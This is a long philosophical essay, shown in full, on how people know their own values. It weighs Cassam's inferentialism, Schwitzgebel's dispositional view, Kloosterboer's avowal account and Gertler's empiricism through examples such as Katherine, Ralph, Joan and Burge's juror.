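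On this reading, Marcel doesn't infer from his suffering that he loves Albertine. Nussbaum writes that the suffering "is itself a piece of self-knowing", and that it reveals his love by constituting it. She also thinks that while Marcel was denying that he loved Albertine, he wasn't loving her. He couldn't have found love through a detached inquiry into his feelings, because such an inquiry would have been a way of avoiding it.

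Cassam replies that the anguish is evidence. People can also feel anguish when they lose someone they depend on but don't love. Perhaps the two kinds of anguish feel different, but Marcel could still mistake one for the other. To know that he loves Albertine, he has to interpret his suffering correctly, which requires some understanding of how people in love react to loss. Cassam also thinks that Marcel loved her before he heard the news. People can be jealous or depressed while denying it, and Cassam sees no reason why love should be different.

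Cassam seems to be right about when the love began. If Marcel had stopped caring about Albertine, it would be hard to explain why the news hurt him so much. On Frankfurt's account, caring makes a person vulnerable to loss, and that vulnerability exists before the loss. It is also doubtful that the intensity of Marcel's anguish could guarantee its meaning. If he had felt nothing for Albertine a week later, he would have had good reason to think that she had only hurt his pride. *Love and Transience in Proust* (2016) challenges Nussbaum's reading of love in *Remembrance of Things Past* as self-regarding, and finds instead a view on which a lover responds to another person whom he can partly know. If love is like that, Marcel needs to know whether he is suffering over Albertine or over his own abandonment, and he can't tell which from the strength of his suffering.

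Nussbaum has a better case for saying that the anguish is more than a symptom. *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* (2016) gives the example of Romeo, who misses Juliet when she is away, looks forward to seeing her and wakes up thinking about her. These feelings are part of being in love, not just signs of it in the way that footprints are signs of a person. The reviewer thinks Cassam can accept this if he allows people to infer a whole from one of its parts. Such an inference would fit most accounts of valuing too. If Scheffler is right, the nurse's distress when a patient gets worse is part of valuing patient care, but she would still need to check whether the other parts are present.

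### Too intellectual, too passive, no room for insight

Cassam considers three objections to his account of how people know their characters, values and emotions. One is that it makes self-knowledge too intellectual. Most adults know something about what they value, but few have a theory of valuing. He answers that the theory can be simple and implicit. A man needs some idea of what generosity is to conclude that he is generous, but he doesn't have to be able to define it.

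Cassam also accepts part of the objection. He thinks self-knowledge is an intellectual achievement and that people who understand more about psychology can know more about themselves. A fastidious man who doesn't know what fastidiousness is won't find out that he is fastidious. This is plausible, although Cassam adds that clever people can deceive themselves too. If he is right, some people's accounts of their own values are considerably better than others', even when everyone is sincere.

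Another objection is that inferentialists treat people as passive observers of attitudes that they help to create. Taylor argues that how we interpret our feelings partly determines what they are. Suppose a woman isn't sure whether she feels remorse or embarrassment about something she did. She thinks that it was wrong, and infers that she feels remorse. Then she decides that it wasn't wrong after all, and the remorse fades. Cassam says that her thoughts both changed the feeling and gave her evidence of what it was.

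This is a good answer to Taylor, but it concedes something to Moran. The woman changed her feeling by reconsidering what she had done, not by studying herself, and on Cassam's own account her judgement helped to determine what she felt. Cassam still denies that making up one's mind provides knowledge without inference. He compares it to working in a souvenir factory, where a worker makes models of Buckingham Palace that are supposed to have 27 windows. She may know without looking that her latest model has 27, but only because she knows how many it should have and that her models usually turn out as she intends. Moran would presumably reply that the worker can miscount the windows, while a person who concludes that something is worth wanting doesn't normally have to check that she wants it. Valuing something seems closer to the factory case, since Martin intended to start caring about evenings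 at home and has to check whether he does.

Moran objects that people who know their attitudes only by inference are alienated from them. Cassam replies that Katherine can infer that she wants another child and recognise the desire as fully her own, perhaps all the more because it shows up in her dreams and fantasies. He then imagines a different Katherine, who has no children and has always been comfortable with that. She worries that she will regret it oneday, persuades herself that she ought to have a child, and eventually comes to want one. This desire follows her judgement, but it may feel alien to her because it doesn't fit her sense of who she is. The example makes it plausible that deliberation can produce alienated desires, but it doesn't show that Katherine can make a desire her own just by finding evidence of it.

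The last objection is that insight can seem to give self-knowledge without inference. Someone reads *Anna Karenina* and recognises himself in Karenin, Anna's cold and unromantic husband. He seems simply to see the resemblance. Cassam answers that the reader can notice it only because he already knows some facts about himself. The novel makes these facts stand out and helps him put them into words, and he then infers that he is cold. Even if he identified strongly with Karenin, that wouldn't prove that he resembled him, and he would have to ask what his identification showed. Cassam adds that even if novels did give people knowledge without inference, inference could still be one of the basic sources of self-knowledge.

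### What counts as inference

Cassam counts many things as inference, including Katherine's months of reflection, an order for a gin and tonic, and a flash of recognition while reading Tolstoy. The *Dialectica* reviewer who gave the example of Romeo notices that the strength of Cassam's claim varies. Sometimes Cassam says that inference is a key source of self-knowledge, which few people would deny, sometimes that it is the normal source, and sometimes that it may always be involved. Kirsch (2015), reviewing the book for *Philosophy in Review*, thinks Cassam is right about much self-knowledge but probably not all of it.

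Cassam prefers to treat all desires alike, so that easy cases differ from hard ones only in how obvious the inference is. But *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* objects that it is ad hoc to suppose that people make unconscious inferences just because the theory needs them. Cassam also defines inferential knowledge in a way that doesn't mention mental processes. On this definition, a person's knowledge is inferential if her justification comes partly from her justification for believing other things. The reviewer asks what those other things would be when someone knows that she believes she is wearing socks, and finds few details in the book.

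Memory is another difficult case. If someone asks Katherine a few days later whether she wants another child, she can simply remember that she does. Cassam suggests that she is still relying on an inference, because she assumes that her desire hasn't changed. That seems a safe assumption after a few days. The nurse may have answered the AI assistant so quickly because she remembered what she cared about when she started work eleven years earlier. If so, she was assuming that her values hadn't changed since then, which seems less safe.

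It is also unclear how people know about their promptings. In *Knowing Your Evidence*, another draft chapter, Cassam argues that knowing them usually takes interpretation as well. He doubts that yearning for another child has a distinctive feel that Katherine could recognise it by. She identifies the feeling partly from its context, including that she has been thinking about a second child for weeks. If she says "I want another one" to herself while folding clothes, she likewise knows what she means only because she knows what has been on her mind.

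This seems to lead to a regress, since Katherine would need some self-knowledge to interpret her promptings, and that self-knowledge would need a source too. Cassam replies that the circularity is harmless. Katherine interprets her feelings in the light of what she knows about her recent thoughts, and those thoughts in the light of other feelings, much like solving simultaneous equations. She doesn't have to know already that she yearns for a child to find out that she does. But Roche, in a review for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, points out that she has to be aware of a feeling before she can interpret it, and that Cassam doesn't explain how she becomes aware of it. Byrne and Paul raise the same problem. Roche adds that explaining this awareness might make inferentialism less plausible. He also thinks that Cassam's main objections to deliberative views don't straightforwardly apply to Byrne's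 rule for desire.

The *Dialectica* reviewer doubts that people identify their feelings from context at all. If Katherine's husband has been pressing her to have another child, the context would fit either a yearning for a baby or a yearning for him to stop, yet she might have no trouble telling which she felt. If she suddenly longed for a cup of tea while thinking about babies, she would hardly mistake that for a longing for a baby. The tea example is convincing, but the husband example is less so, because people under pressure do sometimes confuse wanting something with wanting an argument to end.

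Carruthers agrees with Cassam that self-knowledge rests on evidence, but thinks Cassam leaves out an important kind. Cassam's examples all involve facts about one individual, such as her behaviour and her daydreams, but people can also learn about themselves from what psychologists have discovered about people in general. For instance, people rely on their feelings about an option when they make decisions, and some of those feelings come from the weather, the setting or their mood. Carruthers isn't sure that anyone can separate these from their feelings about the option itself. If the nurse feels relieved when she imagines the management post at the end of a week of night shifts, her relief may be evidence of how much she values patient care, or she may just be tired.

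## Values as patterns of action and feeling

Inferentialists treat the nurse's relief and her overtime record as signs of how much she values patient care. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks valuing consists entirely of patterns of feeling and action like these. He writes in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) that to have an attitude is, at root, "to live a certain way". People who value their marriage tend to say so. They also work through quarrels without begrudging the time, don't seriously consider affairs, are willing to let their careers suffer, and feel alarmed if their spouse's attitude seems to change. On this view, to value a marriage is to fit enough of this pattern, and saying that one values it is a fairly small part of the pattern.

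The pattern includes what a person tends to do, feel, conclude and take for granted. Someone has the attitude if their dispositions are close enough to those ordinary people would regard as typical of it. Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting new people, and few would think he needs some further inner ingredient to count as an extravert.

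Schwitzgebel argues that the same is true of values by imagining aliens who happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They feel pleased when they make such a trade, and they daydream about the praise they will get for bringing home a load of the metal. He thinks we would say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold even if they turned out to be made entirely of balsa wood.

Schwitzgebel's theory resembles Scheffler's, which also treats valuing as a bundle, but it distinguishes less sharply between valuing something and believing it valuable. Schwitzgebel had a neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally lived that way, then he valued the truck over his education, thought it more important and wanted it more, and these three attitudes would differ only subtly. Rafael, who calls football worthless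 but follows it eagerly, seems to be a counterexample. Schwitzgebel could reply that Rafael *judges* football worthless, in that he sincerely endorses the thought when it occurs to him, but doesn't fully believe it.

### What values are and how people know them

Cassam and Lawlor explain how people find out what they want or value, while Schwitzgebel explains what wanting or valuing something is. A person could accept either explanation without the other. For example, someone might think that values are hidden brain states that people infer from their feelings. Someone else might think that values are patterns of living that people often know in themselves through long familiarity, without inference.

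The two claims also differ on how people can be wrong about what they want or value. Katherine asks what causes her daydreams about a baby, and Lawlor takes the cause to be a desire distinct from the daydreams, so all of Katherine's evidence could point to a desire she doesn't have. On Schwitzgebel's view, one part of a pattern can mislead a person about the rest, as a week of overtime might mislead the nurse, but the whole pattern can't be misleading evidence of the value because it is the value.

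In *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* (2015), his comments on Cassam's book, Schwitzgebel agrees that people tend not to know what they really value, though he wonders what Cassam means by "inference". He regards self-knowledge, too, as a set of dispositions. Knowing that one is an extravert includes being able to say so, accepting party invitations expecting a good time, and not being surprised when one laughs in a crowd.

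### Ralph, the believer and the philosopher who comes home late

*Self-Unconsciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes Ralph, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely and well that women and men are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the students who look bright to him are rarely women. He is more surprised when a woman makes an insightful comment than when a man does, although his female students make them just as often. When he helps to hire an office manager, he needs more evidence to be convinced that a woman is clever than that a man is. Ralph may or may not know this about himself. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think that Ralph has more authority on the matter than colleagues who have watched him for years, and Ralph may be at a disadvantage because he doesn't want to be sexist.

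Many people say they believe in a God who sees everything they do and can reward or punish them for ever. Yet in private they do things they wouldn't do in front of any neighbour, even a forgiving one, and they feel even slight fear or remorse only when another person might see them. Schwitzgebel thinks such people are like Ralph and rarely realise it.

Schwitzgebel's remaining example is his own and directly concerns values. He says that he values family over work, and when he stops to think about it, being a good father seems to him vastly more important than giving talks. But he leaves for work early and comes home late, his mind drifts back to philosophy on family holidays, and his growing prestige delights him more than his son's successes at school. His wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* repeats the example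 and gives his answer as "kind of".

### Neither yes nor no

Schwitzgebel means "kind of" as an exact answer. He calls an attitude "in-between" when a person's dispositions are so mixed that it would be wrong to say simply either that they have it or that they lack it. He compares this to a computer that runs reliably unless someone has recently printed a document. It is stable enough for his son to play games on during a flight, but not for a friend who needs to print her dissertation. Someone who knows when it crashes knows all there is to know about its stability, and needn't also ask whether it is *really* stable.

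In-between attitudes don't have to involve prejudice. Alfred, a regional manager, owes part of his success to Bertie, an older colleague who later had to retire in embarrassing circumstances. Alfred sincerely tells his spouse that he is grateful to Bertie. If Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, Alfred would feel grateful, but if Bertie looked sleek and confident, Alfred would resent him. Alfred has both dispositions even while he is working on a client's account and not thinking about Bertie.

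Other philosophers want a more definite answer in such cases. Schwitzgebel argues against them using a professor much like Ralph whose bias concerns race, but the arguments apply to Ralph too:

- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Ralph believes what he argues for. Gendler attributes his other reactions to "aliefs", her word for automatic responses that aren't sensitive to evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often do respond to evidence, as when someone who has started parking in a new place walks the right way without thinking, and that considered political opinions often don't.
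- David Hunter would say that Ralph believes what his conduct suggests. This leaves out how Ralph reasons and which side he takes in an argument.
- Darrell Rowbottom would say that Ralph's belief shifts with his situation. It is then unclear what Ralph believes while he is mowing the lawn.
- Gertler seems to favour saying that Ralph holds both beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks this is confusing unless one adds in which respects he holds each, and anyone who adds that has already given the in-between answer.

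These replies are fairly persuasive, but Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that the facts leave people a choice about how to use a word like "believe" in unclear cases. He thinks they should save it for what matters most, which is how a person lives in general. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone, and who corners a man clearing tables in a diner to tell him that his job is as valuable as writing philosophy. If sincere endorsement were enough for belief, Daniel could check whether he believes in equal respect just by asking himself. He would get a flattering answer and might never notice how he treats people.

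This argument depends on what we want to use the word for. Schwitzgebel grants that when people say what they believe, they are usually telling others where they stand, and that "it's complicated" would often be a misleading reply. The same is true of values. Someone who asks the nurse whether patients come first for her may want a commitment rather than an account of her moods.

### Where self-knowledge is worst

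Schwitzgebel accepts that the transparency method works for fairly trivial attitudes. Someone asked whether he prefers vanilla or chocolate ice cream can think about the ice cream and answer correctly. The preference affects little beyond dessert and has almost no bearing on how he sees himself. The same goes for the belief that it doesn't rain much in California in April. But Schwitzgebel concludes that people tend to have only poor knowledge of the attitudes that are morally central to their lives, including their central values.

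His theory helps to explain the difference. The tendency to say "I value my marriage" is part of two patterns, valuing the marriage and believing that one values it, so a person who says it sincerely has part of both. But this tendency is a minor part of valuing a marriage, so someone can easily have most of what it takes to believe that they value their marriage and very little of what it takes to value it.

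This explains how people can be wrong about their central values, but not why they would know these less well than minor ones. People also have more chances to notice a pattern that runs through their whole lives, which may be why a parent can know so easily that she loves her child. Schwitzgebel's conclusion is more convincing when a value is flattering and competes with another, as family competes with work and patient care with income. People then have a motive to misjudge the comparison, and few keep track of how often they choose one value over the other.

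With some help from his wife, Schwitzgebel has noticed how he divides his attention between work and family. He recommends taking an "icy look" at oneself using simple measures. When he tried this on his conduct at work, he found that he did less than his share of committee work, too often forgot meetings with students, and asked editors for more exceptions than most people do. He warns that people can pick measures that make them look good.

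Schwitzgebel thinks avowals have some value. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* he agrees with Moran that an avowal commits the speaker, and adds that people have to live up to some avowals to make them true. When someone tells him that the department has a new chair, his habits change almost at once, and he takes his forms to the right office. But when he tells himself that his marriage is worth the effort, changing the rest of his life to match is slow and often painful.

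### What people forget

In *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, Schwitzgebel proposes that forgetting is an "unwitting confession" of what a person values. His example is Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to their deaths. In Hannah Arendt's portrait, Eichmann remembered little about his decisions on the transports but vividly remembered an evening by a fireplace with his superior, Reinhard Heydrich. Schwitzgebel admits that he remembers obscure arguments from philosophy articles but not the names of his children's friends' parents. He thinks that what a person remembers and forgets could be a "nearly perfect map" of their values.

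This kind of evidence is useful because people rarely choose what to forget. If the nurse could remember which of last month's patients were afraid of needles, but had to look up the overtime rate, that would carry some weight against her record of changing jobs for money. But "nearly perfect" is surely too strong. Eichmann was on trial for his life and had good reason to say he had forgotten. Many people struggle to remember names, however much they care about the person. Schwitzgebel also describes Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed and drives to it anyway two mornings running. Ben's forgetting shows the strength of a habit, not that he doesn't care about getting to work.

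### Which parts of the pattern count

Schwitzgebel gives no formula for weighing the parts of a pattern. Some dispositions are more central to an attitude than others, and he thinks which ones we emphasise can depend on our interests. He also allows excuses. If a skater doesn't warn the others that the ice is thin because he would enjoy seeing them fall in, his silence doesn't count against his believing that it is thin. The nurse's debts might likewise excuse her for taking only the overtime that paid a premium.

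Excuses have to have a limit, since with enough of them anyone could claim to value anything. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the description useless. If the nurse had an excuse for every shift on which she neglected her patients, nobody could learn what to expect of her from hearing that she values them. He says working out exact principles would be difficult and doesn't attempt it.

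Whether someone holds a value could also depend on whose idea of the attitude one uses. A father who works abroad for ten months of the year and sends his wages home spends much less time with his children than Schwitzgebel does, but in many communities people would say that he puts his family first. Schwitzgebel normally goes by what educated English speakers would regard as typical, though he allows for narrower groups where appropriate. A reader made a related complaint in the comments on Schwitzgebel's *Some Pragmatic Considerations Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2016), a blog post that criticises the view that sincere endorsement is enough for belief. The reader argued that people can find whatever they like in someone else's behaviour, and mentioned conservatives who are furious when told they "don't care" about the poor.

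Schwitzgebel has a partial answer, because his patterns include private thoughts and feelings. Other people see only some of these, so by his own theory they should be slow to say what someone doesn't value. He can also accept that the migrant father and a father who is home every evening value their families in different ways, and that describing those ways is more informative than asking which father values his family more. But the nurse asked for a comparison, and "it depends on what you count" would be a disappointing answer.

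### Weakness of will

A woman who values her health but gives in to her craving for cigarettes may smoke as much as a woman who hardly cares about her health. If values are patterns of living, it can seem that the two women must value their health equally.

This view can at least distinguish them by their feelings. The first woman's pattern includes regretting smoking, worrying about her lungs and repeatedly trying to stop. The sixteenth-century Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming held that people who don't act on what they claim to know don't really know it. Schwitzgebel is a little more lenient, suggesting that sincere avowals may be worth "half or quarter credit", especially when the person feels real guilt for acting against them.

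Schwitzgebel also considers how widely someone departs from what they avow. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground may still fully believe that it will hold him, because little else about him suggests doubt. Ralph's departures are much broader, and include judgements about who is clever as well as lapses in behaviour. This test also works well for the family-and-work case. Staying late at the office might be weakness of will, but Schwitzgebel isn't giving in to temptation when news of his own success pleases him more than news of his son's. He rejects the excuse that the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak, because "the flesh is the spirit, in large part".

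Some people fall short of their moral views without being weak-willed, because they aren't trying to live up to them. Schwitzgebel imagines an ethics professor who teaches that eating meat is wrong and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. She tells a surprised student that she doesn't aspire to be a saint, only to be about as good as the people around her. She feels no conflict and makes no effort to resist, so her pattern of action and feeling differs from that of a lapsed vegetarian who feels guilty.

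Severe addiction is a harder case for the theory. A drinker's craving may affect nearly everything he does, including how he spends his money, which friends he sees and what reasons he finds for having another drink. The test of breadth implies that he only half values being sober. Yet he may want to stop more desperately than a moderate drinker who has never given it much thought. Schwitzgebel could treat the addiction as an excuse and ask how the man would live without the craving, but if it has lasted twenty years, that means ignoring how he has lived for most of his adult life.

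## Whether evidence can settle what a person values without that person's own stance

A man who has drunk heavily for twenty years and badly wants to stop could have a complete record of what he has done and felt, and still ask whether he values being sober. Cassam, Lawlor and Schwitzgebel would tell him to study the record more closely. Other philosophers think the record can't fully answer his question, because the answer depends partly on his own stance on his drinking. Much of their disagreement concerns Katherine, the mother who infers from her daydreams and a pang of envy that she wants a second child.

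### What Katherine is asking

Boyle (2015), discussing Cassam's book in *Critical Study*, accepts that Katherine could realise that she wants another child by paying attention to feelings like these, but he doubts that she would be detecting a desire that was already there. Her feelings are signs of an "incipient" desire, one that is still taking shape, and she is presumably also considering other things she cares about that a second child would make harder. On Boyle's reading, she wants to know whether she could genuinely embrace the decision to have another child, so she has to reach a settled attitude. If she treated this purely as a question of evidence, he thinks, she would be alienated from her desire or in bad faith, rather like the gambler who predicts his next lapse instead of deciding against it.

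Kloosterboer (2024), in *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal*, agrees that Katherine isn't detecting a standing fact, but thinks Boyle has changed the example. Katherine asked whether she wanted another child, not whether to have one. She might want one and decide against it because of her career, since people can't pursue everything they think good. So pointing out that she has a decision to make doesn't help. Boyle still has to explain why her envy and memories couldn't be evidence of the desire.

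The correction seems right, and it applies to values too. The nurse may take the management post because she is in debt, yet still care about her patients as much as before. Her decision settles what she will do, but not what she values. Boyle could still insist that Katherine's desire is too unformed to detect. That is plausible in the first weeks, when she can't tell whether she heard a question or an answer in her head, but less plausible of someone who has longed for a second child for years without admitting it.

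### What makes envy evidence

Kloosterboer defends the view that people can't know their own values without avowing them, because an avowal expresses a commitment. Commitment in her sense is less demanding than endorsement in Moran's. Someone who cares about her job sees it as worthwhile and as a source of reasons, but she needn't have judged that those reasons are good enough. Even a passenger who is afraid of flying takes up a fearful perspective on the flight while judging that it is safe.

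Her first argument opposes the idea that a person can discover a value in her own reactions without avowing anything. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Katherine can't use her envy as evidence until she has identified it as envy. In Lawlor's telling, she notices only an emotion that "could be envy".
2. If she had to infer what each feeling was from other feelings, she could never start, so she presumably knows some of them in another way.
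3. Even then, she has to judge what the envy signifies. It might reveal a deep wish, or she might just be having a grumpy day.
4. To judge this, she has to decide which of her reactions belong together, which are central and which are anomalies.
5. She can't decide this as a detached observer. She has to think about her friend, her son and her own life, and so take up the perspective of at least some of the attitudes in the pattern.
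6. A person can avow an attitude whose perspective she takes up. Katherine's envy is therefore evidence of a desire for a child only in relation to attitudes that she can avow.

Kloosterboer doesn't rely on the second step, since Cassam replies that such circularity is harmless. *Self-Knowing Interpreters* goes further, arguing that nobody can infer anything about her own mind without already knowing the mental states she reasons from, so some self-knowledge can't come from inference. That may be true, but it doesn't show that this self-knowledge involves commitment. Katherine might simply be aware of a pang, as she is aware of a headache.

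The third and fourth steps are true, but an inferentialist can accept them. On Cassam's account, as Gertler notes, Katherine already makes an inference when she identifies her feeling as envy, and she can make another when she judges what it signifies. Inferences commonly depend on background judgements of this kind. A doctor needs years of training to tell whether a shadow on an X-ray matters, but her conclusion that the bone is broken is still an inference from evidence.

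The argument therefore depends on the fifth step, which Kloosterboer supports with an argument of Moran's.

### Treating one's whole mind as data

Moran imagines a man in therapy who talks about his grandmother's death. The therapist treats what he says as data from which to infer his real attitude. When the man says he isn't sure what he feels, the therapist treats this as data too, since he may in fact be sure. The man becomes frustrated and says so, and the therapist treats that the same way. If the man then adopts the therapist's approach and tries to infer his attitude from his own words, Moran argues, those words stop being useful even as evidence, because they were good evidence only while he meant them.

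The same problem would spread to ordinary reasoning. When someone works out that drivers save time by avoiding the tunnel but get lost more easily, he normally then believes it. If he regarded his conclusion as merely a symptom of what he believed, he would have to ask what it was a symptom of, and then treat his answer as a symptom too. Moran concludes that a person can treat any particular thought as data, but can't treat every thought this way. At some point he has to stop inferring what he believes and commit himself to a view of how things are.

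This is convincing about a whole mind, but it supports less than Kloosterboer needs. To interpret her envy, Katherine has to stand by something, such as her belief that she slept badly on Tuesday or that people tend to envy what they want, but it doesn't have to be a desire for a child. Her friend Melissa also has to commit to some premises to interpret Katherine's envy, and so does the doctor with the X-ray.

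Kloosterboer could reply that the doctor's judgement isn't part of the broken bone, whereas Katherine's judgement about her envy is part of her attitude to having children. If she dismisses the envy as a fuss about nothing, that shows something about how much a second child matters to her. This seems right, and it gives Katherine's view of her feelings a significance that Melissa's lacks. But Katherine might dismiss the envy because she is afraid of wanting something her husband doesn't want. Her dismissal would then need explaining too, and Melissa might explain it better than she could. The explanation has to include Katherine's own stance, but it doesn't follow that only she can give it.

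### Failing to know a value and failing to live up to it

Kloosterboer's second argument is about the gap between what people avow and how they live. One person says she cares about her health but never forms healthy habits. Another says the environment matters to him but keeps choosing the more damaging option. Since an avowal also commits the speaker, both may know what they value but be failing to live up to it, and they can fail in this way only if they have the value.

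A change of mind can also produce a gap. Kloosterboer imagines someone who gets up to make green tea and makes lapsang souchong instead. An onlooker has to ask her whether she made a mistake or changed her mind. Similarly, a man who neglects a friend may have let the friend down, may have stopped caring, or may never have cared much. Kloosterboer thinks his conduct alone doesn't show which is true.

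Kloosterboer applies this to Schwitzgebel, who says he values family over work but often seems to put work first. He may be wrong about his values, or he may know them and fall short. Some of what he describes may not be a failure, since a father who loves his family may still think about philosophy on the beach. On her account, Schwitzgebel has to reconsider whether family comes first for him, and work out with his wife what caring for a family requires of him.

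This is a little unfair to Schwitzgebel, whose patterns include feelings as well as conduct. Conduct alone often doesn't show whether the tea drinker made a mistake or changed her mind, but her reactions usually would. She will probably be annoyed when she smells the lapsang if she made a mistake, but not if she changed her mind. Kloosterboer could rightly answer that the annoyance expresses the woman's own stance, since it shows that she still takes green tea to be what she was making. But then other people can sometimes observe a person's stance without asking about it.

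### Joan's marriage

An observer's harder problem is to say what a value requires. Joan avows that she wants to spend the rest of her life with David. To check this, she could consider how faithful she has been so far and how well she copes with setbacks. Kloosterboer agrees that these things matter, but they don't tell Joan what growing old with David will involve. David becomes fond of long, solitary walks, and she finds this hard to accept. She doubts that she can endure their fights, and then doubts that someone who really wanted to be married to him would feel this way.

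Suppose Joan lists everything she has felt and done in the marriage, including anger, sadness, deep affection and a sense of being at home. Kloosterboer can't see how Joan would get from this list to an answer without taking a view of what a marriage should be like and how much ambivalence it can contain. Joan might find that her marriage falls short of a romantic ideal, but then she has to ask why she should hold on to the ideal. Kloosterboer thinks Joan can understand what wanting to be married to David means for her only by trying to live with him. Kloosterboer compares Joan with Proust's Marcel, as the philosopher Robert Pippin reads him. Marcel thinks of himself as a writer long before he writes much, and he has to find out what being a writer means for him by trying and failing to be one.

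This is the most persuasive part of Kloosterboer's case. Cassam and Schwitzgebel both allow that anyone who judges a person by their record has to assume something about what the value requires, as with Engels and his wine. Kloosterboer adds that the person has a say in what it requires. The nurse can reasonably help to decide what devotion to patients requires of someone with debts. But this also makes it easy for people to set a standard that flatters them. As a safeguard, Kloosterboer requires them to negotiate the standard with others, though she gives no rule for whose view should prevail if they can't agree.

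The argument also works better for some values than for others. Joan's avowal is about the rest of her life. If someone asks whether she valued her first career, which ended ten years ago, she has much less left to work out by living.

### Where commitment runs out

Kloosterboer thinks enough neglect can undermine a person's avowal. She compares committing oneself with reasoning. Someone who reasons badly is still reasoning, but someone whose thoughts simply drift from one thing to another isn't. In the same way, a woman can neglect her job at times and still care about it. But if she doesn't want to do it well, makes no effort, feels nothing when it goes well or badly, has no regrets and shrugs off all criticism, it means nothing to say that she is committed to it. Trivial attitudes have no such limit, since a person can accept that something is true and overlook it a moment later.

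This concedes a lot to observers, because it means evidence can settle that a person doesn't value something, whatever she avows. The threshold isn't sharp, and Kloosterboer thinks the person and those around her have to work out whether she has fallen below it, but in extreme cases there would be little to discuss.

An avowal does not similarly settle that a person values something. Kloosterboer says that avowing a value is necessary but not sufficient for knowing that one holds it, and that the knowledge may be only provisional, because the person still has to live up to the commitment. She also allows that people can care about things they have never avowed, though they don't yet know that they care.

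Kloosterboer's claim seems too strong even as a claim about knowledge. Murray's police officer sincerely believes in racial equality, but his self-esteem depends on a sense of racial superiority. Suppose he learns this from a psychologist and is horrified. He now knows something important about what he cares about, though he would never avow it. To defend her claim, Kloosterboer would have to deny either that he knows this or that it is a form of caring. She would do better to say that a person must avow a value to take responsibility for it, a point she also makes.

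### Gertler's two jurors

Even if Kloosterboer is right that valuing something involves taking a stance on it, it doesn't follow that people know their values *through* taking that stance. This distinction is central to Gertler's defence of empiricism in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*. Empiricists hold that self-knowledge rests on the same kinds of support as other factual knowledge, such as evidence or a reliable process. Agentialists hold that in the central cases it rests on a special entitlement, which people have because they can form and revise attitudes for reasons.

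Agentialism can seem not to be about knowledge at all. Someone knows where her dog is only if the dog's location controls what she believes about it, but when a person makes up her mind, she controls the attitude she is supposed to know about. Gertler nevertheless takes agentialism seriously as a theory of knowledge, and reconstructs Burge's argument from critical reasoning. On this reconstruction, rational people ought to check their beliefs against their evidence, so they must be able to, and they can't unless they know what they believe.

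An empiricist can accept all of this. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, held that people know their own minds through a self-scanning process in the brain and that they need this knowledge to direct their thinking. Burge's argument threatens empiricism only if he adds that nobody can reason critically about a belief she knows of only empirically. Burge supports this with the example of a juror who realises that his evidence against the defendant is weak but finds that he still believes the defendant is guilty. Burge thinks this juror knows of his belief only as an observer would.

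Gertler adds a second juror, who stops believing that the defendant is guilty as soon as she realises that the evidence is weak. Burge's juror has to repeatedly imagine the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Gertler points out that both jurors could have discovered their belief in the same way. Perhaps each pictured the defendant, noticed that he *seemed* guilty, and inferred that they believed he was. The jurors differ only afterwards, in how their belief responds to reasons.

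Gertler illustrates the difference with Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before his injury, he could simply salute when an officer came in. With his new prosthetic arm, he had to think about flexing a biceps he no longer had. A person occupies what she calls the "agential position" on doing something if the person can do it directly on the basis of their reasons. Gallegos lost this position on saluting and could regain it with practice. On her account, an avowal conveys that the speaker occupies this position on the avowed attitude and holds that attitude for reasons the speaker endorses.

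Agentialists might reply that the second juror knows the *outcome* of her reasoning in a special way, since she doesn't have to check whether she still believes the defendant is guilty. Gertler offers several empirical explanations for this. The juror may infer from the weakness of the evidence that she no longer believes it, and this inference is reliable because her beliefs follow her evidence. She may also have learned from experience that her beliefs usually follow her evidence when she has little emotional stake in the matter.

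Gertler answers Boyle's charge that Katherine would be alienated if she relied on evidence. Katherine could infer that she wants another child, then learn that a pregnancy would endanger her life, and find that she no longer wants one. She would have discovered the desire by observation, but it would still respond directly to her reasons.

The argument also helps explain why knowing one's values is often hard. Martin, the executive who is bored at home, resembles Gallegos with the new arm. He knows why his children deserve his time, but he can't start caring about his evenings with them directly for those reasons. Gertler doesn't think less of people in this position, and suggests that the juror who struggles against his belief may deserve as much credit as one who has no need to.

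Burge would object that if a realisation merely causes a belief to disappear, the connection between them isn't rational. Gertler answers that it is rational if it is direct and follows a norm such as keeping one's beliefs in line with the evidence. This is a reasonable answer for belief, but the corresponding norm for values is harder to identify. Gertler grants that agentialism may still be true. She claims only to have shown that empiricists can explain what is special about avowals and critical reasoning, and her case for that is strong.

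### Whether agency explains anything

In *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, Campbell and Greenberg (2023) challenge agentialism more directly. They point out that people often don't know what they are doing. A woman may give government secrets to the enemy while believing he is an ally, and someone standing on a cat's tail may find out only when the cat shrieks. So even if believing is something people do, this doesn't yet explain how they know what they believe. Agentialists have to say what kind of doing believing is, which Campbell and Greenberg think presents them with a dilemma.

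The claim about agency is implausibly strong. Its defenders could say that believing is like ordinary intentional action, and someone stockpiling baked beans does know what she is doing without looking in her trolley. But people can't form beliefs just by deciding to. In an example from the philosopher William Alston, even half a billion dollars wouldn't enable someone to believe at will that the United States is still a British colony.

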